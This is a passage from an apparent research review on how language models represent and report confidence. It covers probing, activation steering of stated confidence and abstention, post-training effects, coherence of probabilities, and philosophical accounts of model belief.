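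Laubrock's study provides the main evidence on the other side. Laubrock asked models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes distinguished the two well, but the models' answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. In the two model families with published checkpoints for each stage, the change came during supervised fine-tuning. A probe trained on the base model still worked on the tuned model's hidden states for the text itself, but at the position where the model gives its answer, post-training had reorganized the information and, in some models, degraded it. Post-training had the opposite effect on answers about negated statements, where several models learned to use information about truth that their base versions had not used. Laubrock concludes that post-training mainly changes how a model reads out what it represents.

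These comparisons favour the output-only view, though they leave room for some damage near the output. None of them gives both versions of a model the same answers to hard questions and measures how well each version's hidden states predict which answers are right. That test would remove the effect of the two versions making different mistakes. Training probes at several tokens would also show whether a signal that seemed weaker had only moved to a different token.

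### Information the model doesn't use

A probe can also find information that does not affect the model's behaviour. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that a probe could predict, with good calibration, whether an intermediate answer in a model's reasoning was correct, but the models kept checking answers that were already right. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe could detect that a model was working from a corrupted intermediate step, but the model's stated confidence depended mostly on whether the final output looked plausible.

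Training can also change a model's output without a visible change in what a probe can read. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* followed an OLMo-3 model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's recall of information from the prompt fell from 59% to 51%, while the accuracy of a newly fitted probe showed no trend. As the paper notes, the lack of a trend doesn't prove that the information stayed constant. The paper also doesn't establish whether the model ever relied on the signal the probe found. To find out, researchers have to change that signal inside the model and see whether its answers or stated confidence change too.

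## Changing internal signals and watching the behaviour

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* gives a clear example of a readable signal that the model doesn't use. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, probes could predict the model's stated confidence from the hidden states at several tokens after an answer. Changing the hidden state at some of those tokens had no effect on the stated confidence, whereas changing it at the line break straight after the answer did.

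The usual way to make such a change is activation steering. Researchers run the model on two groups of examples, such as answers given with high and with low confidence. At one layer, they average the hidden states of each group and subtract one average from the other, which gives a direction $\mathbf{v}$. While the model processes a new prompt, they add a multiple of that direction to its hidden state:

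$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the high-confidence group, and a negative one pushes it away. The weights stay the same. If the direction causes a behaviour, that behaviour should change as $\alpha$ changes.

### When stated confidence forms

A model might compute its confidence only when asked, or compute it earlier and retrieve the result. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers gave Gemma a trivia question, its own answer, and then a request to rate that answer. Gemma processes text from left to right, so the hidden state at the line break after the answer can't depend on the request.

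Steering changed the rating most at layers 21 to 25 when applied at the line break, and at layers 30 to 35 when applied at the last token before the rating, as expected if the information moves from the line break to that token. The researchers also copied the line-break state from a question Gemma had rated with low confidence into one it had rated with high confidence. The rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying between two high-confidence questions changed the rating less, so the state carries more than the content of the answer.

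The researchers then blocked the model from reading particular earlier tokens. When the model could no longer read the question or the answer from the rating position, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control test. When it couldn't read the line break from there, up to 21% changed, but only with a short prompt. With more than a hundred tokens between the line break and the rating position, this block had no effect, probably because the information also travels through the tokens in between.

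The stated confidence seems to form just after the answer, before the model has any sign that a rating will follow. The same position mattered on mathematics problems and MMLU, in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in most of the tests on Magistral Small, a reasoning model. Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while the line-break state explained 38%. This helps explain how stated confidence can differ from answer probability. But on these trivia questions, Gemma's ratings were no better than its average token probability at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

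### Steering the decision to answer

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether a model's confidence affects its decision to answer a question or abstain, and not just the rating it gives. They turned 1,000 difficult factual questions into four-option multiple choice and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They left out a Llama model because it abstained only 4% of the time.

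In the first phase, the models had to answer. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and corrected it with a temperature fitted on 1,000 other questions. In a separate prompt, they asked each model to rate its confidence in its answer, using one of ten classes from "no chance" to "almost certain".

The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% in the first phase. Its confidence from the first phase predicted its abstentions much better than did the question's difficulty, the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia, or the question's topic and form. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain.

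The abstentions were not very selective, though. GPT-4o's answer probability had an AUROC of 0.75, so keeping the same number of answers, but only those with the highest probability, would probably have left around 80% correct.

In the third phase, the researchers steered only Gemma, because steering requires access to hidden states. They chose 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining and 25 on which it did so only slightly. They used the difference between the two groups' average hidden states as the steering direction. On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained about 28% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer fell from 59.2% to 53.7% between the two extremes.

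The direction clearly controls abstention, but it is less clear that it represents confidence. The researchers built it from the gap between the best answer's probability and the probability of abstaining, so it might just as well represent readiness to pick option 5, the abstain option. They tried to address this with a mediation analysis, which splits an effect among the routes it could take. The analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when option 5 was more probable than every real answer. The first route, the "confidence shift", is therefore a change in the same gap that decides whether Gemma abstains, so the analysis was almost bound to give it a large share of the effect. A direction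 taken from the first phase, when Gemma couldn't abstain, would make a cleaner test. The researchers preferred second-phase states because they wanted the representation the model uses while deciding.

In the fourth phase, the prompt told the models to answer only if they were more than $T$% confident, with $T$ running from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. Both the threshold and the confidence from the first phase affected abstention. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it abstained half the time was roughly

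$$T_{50} = 1.80 \times \text{confidence} - 97.6$$

with confidence in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have $T_{50}$ equal to its confidence. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o's $T_{50}$ was only 46%, against 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek. The models were thus more cautious than the instruction required, by very different amounts.

The results also depended on the prompt's wording. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that made Gemma always abstain at a threshold of 100%. So Gemma's confidence can govern when it abstains, but not under every reasonable wording of the prompt.

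### Which measure of confidence predicts abstention

Kumaran and colleagues also compared how well different measures of confidence predicted free abstention in the second phase. The table gives the pseudo-R² of each prediction, which measures how much better it is than always predicting the average abstention rate. The controls are difficulty, relevant text on Wikipedia, and topic and form.

| Predictors | GPT-4o | Gemma | DeepSeek | Qwen |
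|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls only | 0.044 | 0.084 | 0.034 | 0.055 |
| Controls and raw answer probability | 0.063 | 0.091 | 0.043 | 0.055 |
| Controls and temperature-scaled probability | 0.153 | 0.143 | 0.191 | 0.121 |
| Controls and stated confidence | 0.148 | 0.175 | 0.147 | 0.125 |
| Controls and both of the last two | 0.215 | 0.207 | 0.233 | 0.155 |

For GPT-4o, the temperature-scaled probability adds 0.109 to the controls, while the raw probability adds only 0.019. The paper suggests that calibration makes the probability a better measure of the model's latent confidence. If so, the temperature-scaled probability would be a good candidate for the uncertainty the model uses.

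A simpler explanation is that temperature scaling spreads out probabilities that were crowded near 1. GPT-4o's temperature was 4.1, which turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.57 and one of 0.9999 into 0.80 if the three other options are equally likely. The step between them grows from about 0.01 to 0.23. This matters because the regression that predicts abstention assumes that equal steps in confidence have equal effects on the log-odds of abstaining. The researchers rule out an effect of scale because the advantage remained when they standardized both measures. But standardizing shifts and stretches the whole scale evenly, so it can't undo the crowding. A regression on the log-odds of the raw probability would be fairer. With two options, it would give exactly the same predictions as one on the log-odds of the scaled probability, because scaling only divides those log-odds by a constant.

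The result shows that differences among answers with raw probabilities close to 1 still affect what the model does. This is evidence that post-training did not erase those differences in these models, although it may have reduced some of them. The result gives little evidence about whether the model computes a calibrated probability.

The results for stated confidence also give no general reason to prefer a recalibrated quantity. Isotonic regression cut its ECE from between 0.16 and 0.27 to at most 0.032. (The text gives the new range as 0.005 to 0.032, but the supplementary table has 0.001 for GPT-4o.) The AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.60, so most of the improvement came from moving the numbers close to average accuracy, as with Model A. If recalibration brought a reading closer to the model's working uncertainty, it should also have improved the prediction of abstention. After recalibration,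 the contribution of stated confidence beyond what the temperature-scaled probability explained rose for GPT-4o (from 0.061 to 0.070) and Qwen (from 0.035 to 0.062) but fell for Gemma (from 0.064 to 0.019) and DeepSeek (from 0.043 to 0.011).

In all four models, stated confidence was worse than answer probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it improved predictions of when the model would abstain. This agrees with the later experiment in which Kumaran found that stated confidence follows commitment to an answer more closely than it follows correctness.

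Gemma's hidden states just before its answer predicted later abstention even after the researchers accounted for both kinds of confidence (AUROC 0.77). A probe on the same states predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below that of the answer probability, so better information about correctness doesn't explain the result. Something else in those states affects abstention, but the researchers don't identify it.

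### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar used steering to study why stated confidence differs from accuracy. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on four datasets: MMLU, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MATH, a set of competition problems. To measure accuracy, they had the model answer each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of right answers. To measure stated confidence, they used a separate prompt to ask the model how sure it was that it could solve the problem, and told it not to solve it. Like P(IK), this confidence is a forecast, made without a finished answer to assess.

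They show the geometry only for the base version of Qwen. In that model, the accuracy probe's reading correlated at 0.80 with the model's actual success rate. On new questions, the probes explained 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions would be about as close to perpendicular. The different prompts may partly explain this, since changing only the prompt made truth directions almost perpendicular in other work.

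A removal test gives stronger evidence that information about accuracy and information about stated confidence overlap very little in this model. When Miao and Ungar deleted ten accuracy-predicting directions from the hidden states, a probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. When they deleted ten directions for stated confidence instead, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%.

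Their most surprising result came from prompts that ask for a confidence and a solution together. They compared accuracy and confidence directions, each obtained by subtracting averages. When the prompt asked only for confidence, the cosine similarity between the two directions rose to +0.26. With the joint prompt it fell as low as −0.63, so states associated with higher confidence pointed away from those associated with success. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model treats signs of effort as signs of competence. But the joint prompt asks for the confidence first, and they say that they took hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Written reasoning therefore can't have caused the reversal, which must come from the request itself or from the model's preparation for solving the problem.

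To steer stated confidence, they asked the same questions with eleven different instructions, many of which urged caution. For each question, they subtracted the average state behind ratings below 25% from the average behind ratings above 75%, which controls for the question's difficulty. The resulting direction changed mean stated confidence on MATH as follows:

| Model | α = −0.75 | No steering | α = +0.75 |
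|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 23% | 65% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18% | 45% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 66% | 93% |

A direction computed on MATH also worked on the other datasets, though Qwen's confidence on MMLU ranged only from 58% to 69%. The exact sizes of the effects are somewhat uncertain because Llama's mean confidence on MMLU without steering is 48.5% in one of the paper's tables and 18.7% in another. The choice of steering direction can't explain that difference, since neither result involved steering. The direction may also partly represent the instructions, because low ratings tended to come from prompts that told the model to give low ratings.

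The last step aligns the two signals. For each question, the accuracy probe estimates the chance of success, and isotonic regression calibrates the estimate. Miao and Ungar use separate questions to measure the average confidence at each steering strength, then choose the strength that should bring the model's stated confidence to the probe's estimate. They average the stated confidence over 50 samples. On MATH, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. These are reductions by factors of about 4, 11 and 3, whereas Miao and Ungar report factors of four to seven in the paper's summary.

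This works as a repair, but all the new information comes from the probe, and a developer could show the probe's estimate to the user directly. Steering along the confidence direction makes the model state that estimate, but doesn't show whether the model could have used the accuracy signal itself. To test that, Miao and Ungar would have had to steer along the accuracy direction and check whether stated confidence changed with it.

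The two signals can still interact despite their geometry. Steering confidence under the joint prompt made the solutions less accurate, so the researchers steered confidence in a separate run from the problem-solving.

### A direction for hedging

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in a model's hidden states that controls how confident its wording sounds, which is the form of confidence most users see. They studied instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with seven or eight billion parameters. A larger Llama model scored how much doubt each answer expressed. To find the direction, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state for questions with assertive answers from the average for questions with doubtful ones. Adding the direction made the models hedge more, and subtracting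 it made them hedge less. A direction computed from TriviaQA also worked on two other sets of factual questions, although Qwen responded more weakly than the other two models.

Hedging was only moderately related to semantic entropy, the spread of meanings among a model's sampled answers. For Llama, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA but 0.05 on PopQA, another question set. Ji and colleagues steered the models so that their hedging matched their semantic entropy more closely. Averaged over the three datasets, the results for two of the models were:

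| | Llama, before → after | Mistral, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Confident wrong answers | 32.4% → 22.3% | 46.9% → 29.1% |
| Right answers | 48.5% → 46.4% | 45.3% → 43.4% |
| Refusals | 19.1% → 27.9% | 7.8% → 21.2% |

About two thirds of the drop in confident errors came from refusals, and the rest came from wrong answers that were now hedged. Few right answers were lost, so the intervention did more than increase refusals and hedging on all answers alike. Semantic entropy is computed from a model's own samples without labels, so those samples already contained information about which answers to doubt, but the models' wording hadn't reflected it. This is good evidence that the fault lies in how the models express uncertainty. The experiment covered only tuned models, however, so it doesn't show that post-training introduced the fault.

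### The size of the push, and the missing base models

Adding a large enough vector to a model's hidden state can make the model do things it would never do otherwise. Kumaran and colleagues added vectors no longer than 6% of the typical hidden state at the same layer. In Miao and Ungar's table, the strongest vectors are 75% as long as the hidden state, and their search for the right strength went up to 200%. Vectors this large may put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt produces, and a smooth rise in stated confidence doesn't rule this out. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* handled this better by keeping its changes to hidden states within the natural variation between questions and by using only states the model had produced itself in its swap test.

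Successful steering also doesn't show that the model normally relies on the direction. Removing the natural signal tests that more directly. Replacing Gemma's internal state at the line break with an average over many questions only partly disrupted its ratings. Either the ratings also depend on other positions and layers, or the model can compensate for the loss.

Neither the abstention study nor the study of accuracy and confidence directions was designed to measure the effect of post-training. Kumaran and colleagues tested no base models. Miao and Ungar came closer by applying confidence directions from base models to the tuned versions. The tuned Llama's mean stated confidence was 88% without steering, 11% with the strongest negative steering and 96% with the strongest positive steering. The confidence direction therefore still affects stated confidence after post-training, but this doesn't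 show whether the accuracy direction does too. One could test that by steering along the accuracy direction in both the base and tuned versions of a model. If stated confidence moved with the steering only in the base model, post-training would have weakened the connection. If it did so in neither, the connection was probably missing before post-training.

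## Whether a model has a single underlying uncertainty

Anyone who asks whether preference training damages a model's uncertainty assumes that the model has one. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who call a model 75% confident usually mean it literally, as a claim about a state inside the model that helps to cause what it does. Whether such a state exists need not matter to an engineer who only wants useful numbers. But it matters to the many researchers who want honest models, and they point out that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have degrees of confidence, but they find the evidence inconclusive and add that current methods may not measure these states even if they exist.

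A person can be 90% sure of answers that are right only 70% of the time. Similarly, if a model has an underlying uncertainty, the measure that best matches its accuracy may not be the one that reflects that uncertainty.

### Probabilities in the output

The answer distribution is the obvious candidate, but its probabilities belong to tokens, while confidence concerns claims. Keeling and Street look for a rule to connect the two. One could ask "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and read off the probability of "Yes", but "sure" and "absolutely" mean the same thing. One could add those in, and then divide by the total for all ways of saying yes or no, because some probability always goes to irrelevant tokens:

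$$\text{confidence} = \frac{p(\text{yes and synonyms})}{p(\text{yes and synonyms}) + p(\text{no and synonyms})}$$

This rule still ignores answers like "probably" and "unsure", and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability on "yes" with 12% on "probably". That problem is small when the prompt makes such answers unlikely. More seriously, two questions with the same meaning can get different probabilities, so any such rule has to favour one wording arbitrarily.

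Repeated sampling has a similar weakness, since the results depend on the temperature and on any cut-off for unlikely tokens. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1 with no cut-off, because the model learned its probabilities at that setting. This is a good reason for a base model but a weaker one for a tuned model, whose distribution may be a policy for what to say rather than a forecast. If a tuned model answers two questions with the same near-certainty but acts differently on them, that is evidence against treating its answer distribution as its uncertainty.

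Recalibrated probabilities are an odd candidate for a model's underlying uncertainty, because the correction usually comes from labels of right and wrong answers, and that information may not be represented in the model. Recalibration would lower confidence both in a model that is really overconfident and in one that only sounds overconfident. To count as the model's own uncertainty, the recalibrated probabilities should predict its behaviour better than the raw ones do, beyond any effect of the change of scale. With two options, temperature scaling can't pass this test, because it only changes the scale. Needing a different temperature for each task would also count against this candidate, because the model would then have a different "true" scale for each test set.

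### Standards for an internal signal

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) prefer to look for beliefs inside the model. Economists can measure people's confidence by offering them bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. Researchers can, however, read and change its hidden states. The paper proposes four standards for deciding whether an internal signal represents a belief, and a signal can meet them to different degrees.

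| Standard | What the signal should do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Be mostly right about settled facts that the model should know | Performance near chance on such facts |
| Coherence | Obey the rules of probability, and stay the same when a sentence is reworded | High confidence in both a claim and its negation |
| Uniformity | Be readable in the same way across subjects | A different probe needed for each subject |
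| Use | Guide the model's output as a belief would | No change in output when researchers alter the signal |

No standard is enough alone. The early probes that failed on negation had met the accuracy standard, because they were right over 80% of the time on common facts without negated statements. Coherence can't identify a belief either, because "true and easy to verify" can pass the same checks as "true". Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity. In one study, the direction for truth differed between positively and negatively worded statements about cities. They say that if a model tracks truth piecemeal, it has beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them.

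The correctness probes described earlier do fairly well on accuracy but badly on uniformity, since most transferred poorly between tasks. Researchers have mostly not tested whether models use the signals these probes detect. They have changed abstention and stated confidence by steering, but they built the steering directions from those behaviours rather than from correctness. So no published signal clearly meets all four standards.

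The accuracy standard also makes a sincerely overconfident model hard to recognise, because a signal counts as belief-like partly by being accurate. Herrmann and Levinstein limit this problem by requiring accuracy only on settled questions, which they see as a starting point for later research into false beliefs.

### One number behind many choices

Another approach defines a model's uncertainty as whatever best explains its choices. Some philosophers hold that a system has certain beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming it holds those beliefs and acts rationally. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, based a test on this idea. They gave nine models 500 cases from each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a given player in a game of hidden roles is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social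 science experiment will score higher. For each case, they asked for one numerical probability, two ratings on five-step scales and 13 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to take a bet at stated odds.

They assumed that a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1 lies behind all 16 responses to a case. The chance of saying yes to decision $j$ is then

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\mathrm{logit}(z)$$

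where logit means log-odds and $\beta_j$ is positive, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. They inferred $z$ from some of the responses to a new case and used it to predict the rest.

For the most capable models, these predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Adding a second hidden number, which should help if the models had two separate kinds of uncertainty, did not detectably improve the predictions. In the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses combined. Weaker models were less coherent. They often acted only at a higher probability when the same decision was framed as a bet.

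This is the best evidence so far for a single underlying uncertainty, and it covers recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. But each prompt described the case, so several separate processes responding to the same details, such as a patient's age, would also produce responses that line up along one dimension. Smolin and Wilder also didn't measure token probabilities or hidden states, which most often disagree with stated confidence. And a consistently overconfident model could easily pass their test.

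In a further experiment, two models wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about each case and gave a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. A model that reasons may therefore have no fixed uncertainty about a question until it has reasoned, which makes it hard to compare with a base model that answers immediately.

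### Different wordings of the same question

If a single underlying uncertainty determined a model's outputs, rewording a question should hardly change its answers. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mapping from Meaning*, using 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, always sampling twelve answers per question but varying the number of paraphrases used.

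They converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and used the total variance of the vectors as the model's uncertainty. They measured sensitivity to wording as the share of this variance that is between paraphrases rather than within them. This share isn't zero even if wording has no effect, because each paraphrase's average over $n$ samples still varies by chance, with $1/n$ of the variance of a single sample. They use "calibration" to mean AUROC, which this report calls discrimination.

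| Paraphrases × samples | AUROC on TriviaQA, base → chat | AUROC on Natural Questions, base → chat | Sensitivity on TriviaQA, base → chat | Sensitivity on Natural Questions, base → chat | Sensitivity if wording had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 12 | 0.875 → 0.792 | 0.778 → 0.681 | – | – | – |
| 2 × 6 | 0.878 → 0.818 | 0.783 → 0.711 | 34.0% → 38.0% | 25.5% → 32.1% | 16.7% |
| 3 × 4 | 0.881 → 0.828 | 0.781 → 0.716 | 38.0% → 40.7% | 32.0% → 36.5% | 25.0% |
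| 4 × 3 | 0.881 → 0.825 | 0.779 → 0.729 | 44.2% → 46.3% | 40.3% → 43.9% | 33.3% |
| 6 × 2 | 0.881 → 0.836 | 0.779 → 0.731 | 52.8% → 53.5% | 53.4% → 54.6% | 50.0% |

Both models' sensitivity exceeded the values in the last column, and the chat model was always more sensitive. However, the formula probably exaggerates the difference between the models. It adds a tiny constant to the numerator and twice that constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so a question on which all twelve answers agree scores 50%. A chat model that repeats itself more often will therefore score higher in the first few rows, whether or not wording affects it. In the last row, where this should matter least, the two models differ by only 0.7 and 1.2 percentage points.

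The AUROC results are more convincing. Spreading the samples over six paraphrases barely helped the base model but raised the chat model's AUROC by 0.044 on TriviaQA and 0.050 on Natural Questions. This closed about half of the gap between the two models, so at least that half was not due to lost information. The rest could be due to lost information or to differences in the mistakes the two models make. Cox and colleagues think RLHF caused the chat model's sensitivity to phrasing, but Llama 2 Chat also went through supervised fine-tuning, and the results come from a single pair of models from 2023.

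Paraphrasing the question also improved AUROC for GPT-3.5. On TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.790 with six answers to one wording, 0.835 with twelve answers to one wording, and 0.849 with six answers to six wordings. Raising the temperature improved AUROC too but, unlike paraphrasing, made the answers less accurate.

Cox and colleagues treat the average distribution over all wordings of a question as the model's true distribution for the question's meaning. Keeling and Street had considered something similar in a footnote, but said it would need an independent argument for why the model's confidence should be found there. The better AUROC is a practical reason to use the average, but it doesn't show that the model holds or uses such an average.

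### Whether the probabilities add up

If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.6, the two answers can't both reflect one coherent degree of confidence. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested for this inconsistency with 160 items, each with three possible labels, only one of which applied. For every label, they asked whether it was true that the label applied and whether it was true that it did not. The two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1.

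The probabilities a model gives to a claim and its negation should add up to 1. For Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open model, the token probabilities missed this total by 0.293 on average and the stated probabilities by 0.122. The token probabilities added up to about 0.74 on average, and the stated ones to about 1.05. By its token probabilities, the model rejected both the claim and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. These failures were no rarer where the model was more confident, which suggests that they come from how it handles negated questions rather than from doubt about the label.

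Tuned models don't always fail this way. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Imannezhad and colleagues in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to almost exactly 1. But coherent probabilities can still be uninformative. A system that always gives each of the three labels a probability of 1/3 and its negation 2/3 passes every coherence check, but its probabilities, like Model A's, don't distinguish one question from another.

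None of these tests compares a base model with its tuned version, so they can't show whether preference training makes probabilities less coherent. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, suggest that the human-like errors they found may come from training to predict the next token. If so, base models should already show some of the incoherence. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) reports that coherent probabilities can be extracted from a model's internal representations, and suggests that information is lost when the model writes its judgment as text. But the method imposes the rules of probability on what it extracts, so a coherent result is weak evidence that the model itself had coherent probabilities.

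### Several signals, or several readings of one

Weak agreement between readings is poor evidence against a single source. Suppose that every reading reflects one hidden uncertainty plus an error of its own, and that the errors are independent. If reading $i$ has a correlation of $\lambda_i$ with the hidden quantity, then two readings correlate with each other at

$$\rho_{ij} = \lambda_i\lambda_j$$

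Two measures that each correlate at 0.5 with the same underlying uncertainty will correlate at only 0.25 with each other. Ni and colleagues found correlations of 0.13 to 0.38 between stated confidence and token probability, so the two could both reflect a single uncertainty.

In one psychological account of human confidence, people have coherent probabilities but read them with some noise. If each remembered example has a chance $d$ of being misread, a true probability $P$ produces an average judgment of $(1-2d)P + d$. Judgments of a claim and its negation then still add up to 1 on average, while judgments of three possibilities, exactly one of which must be true, add up to $1 + d$. So people's answers can break the rules of probability even if they come from a single coherent source. Zhu and Griffiths found that language models fit a different account better, in which judgments come from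 Bayesian inference on a few mental samples. Simple noise also can't explain why Qwen's token probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 0.74, which requires a bias against "yes" in how the probabilities are read.

Weak correlations between readings are weaker evidence against a single underlying uncertainty than a case where one reading predicts correctness better and another predicts the model's choices better. If all readings share one source and their errors are independent, the reading closest to that source should predict both better. Kumaran and colleagues found otherwise in Gemma, where stated confidence predicted correctness worse than answer probability did but predicted abstention better. One source with independent errors can't produce this reversal.

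The errors may not be independent, though. A general habit of caution could lower a model's stated confidence and also make it abstain more often, even if the model has a single underlying uncertainty. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that the readings differ by more than noise. Someone could also defend the claim of a single uncertainty against almost any result by adding another habit.

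One way to test whether a model has a single underlying uncertainty is to change what it knows and see whether all measures of its uncertainty move together. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found high confidence when the prompt contained evidence that fitted the question and low confidence when the evidence was irrelevant. A similar experiment would be much more informative if it recorded stated confidence, answer probability, a probe's output and abstention at once. If a relevant passage moved all four, while an instruction to be cautious moved only stated confidence and abstention, there would be much better support for the idea that the model has one uncertainty and a separate habit of expressing it. Running the experiment on both a base model and its tuned version would also show whether post-training had made the measures diverge.

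### Indifference to truth

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) differs from all three views of the error. It draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who contrasted lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it, with bullshit, which is speech produced without concern for whether it is true. DeVilling argues that RLHF produces bullshit because it rewards answers for seeming helpful and assured rather than for being well supported. On this account, the fault is not that the model has false beliefs or has lost track of its uncertainty, since a model could be perfectly calibrated internally, with 60% confidence in a date, and still state the date as fact.

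That much agrees with the output-only view. But indifference is a stronger claim than overconfidence, and the two predict different results. Let $s$ be an internal signal of correctness, such as a probe's score, and suppose that the chance of a hedge in the answer follows

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\Pr(\text{hedge}) = a - b\,s$$

If preference training lowers only $a$, it biases the model towards confidence, so the model hedges less overall but still hedges most where it is least likely to be right. If training pushes $b$ towards zero, the model's wording no longer depends on its chance of being right, as DeVilling's account requires. Measuring $a$ and $b$ after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training would be a fair test of the claim.

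DeVilling's paper is conceptual and reports no new data, and existing results give its argument mixed support. One leading reward model penalised hedges on right answers almost equally often whether or not it could identify the right answer, which supports the argument. But most of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested usually scored right answers above wrong ones when neither was hedged, so DeVilling's claim that truth plays no part in the reward is too strong. Zhou and colleagues also found that chat models' answers were right more often when they expressed certainty than when they hedged, although the wording was far too confident.

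DeVilling also describes a model that gave the current time in Tokyo, then admitted when challenged that it had no access to a clock. The model may have had the relevant information and ignored it at first, or it may have given way only because the user objected. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) similarly argues that experiments in which models abandon right answers under pressure don't establish how a model's reports relate to its beliefs. A better test would challenge right and wrong answers equally often. If the model withdrew both at the same rate, that would suggest it apologizes without regard to the truth, which is how DeVilling thinks it makes assertions.
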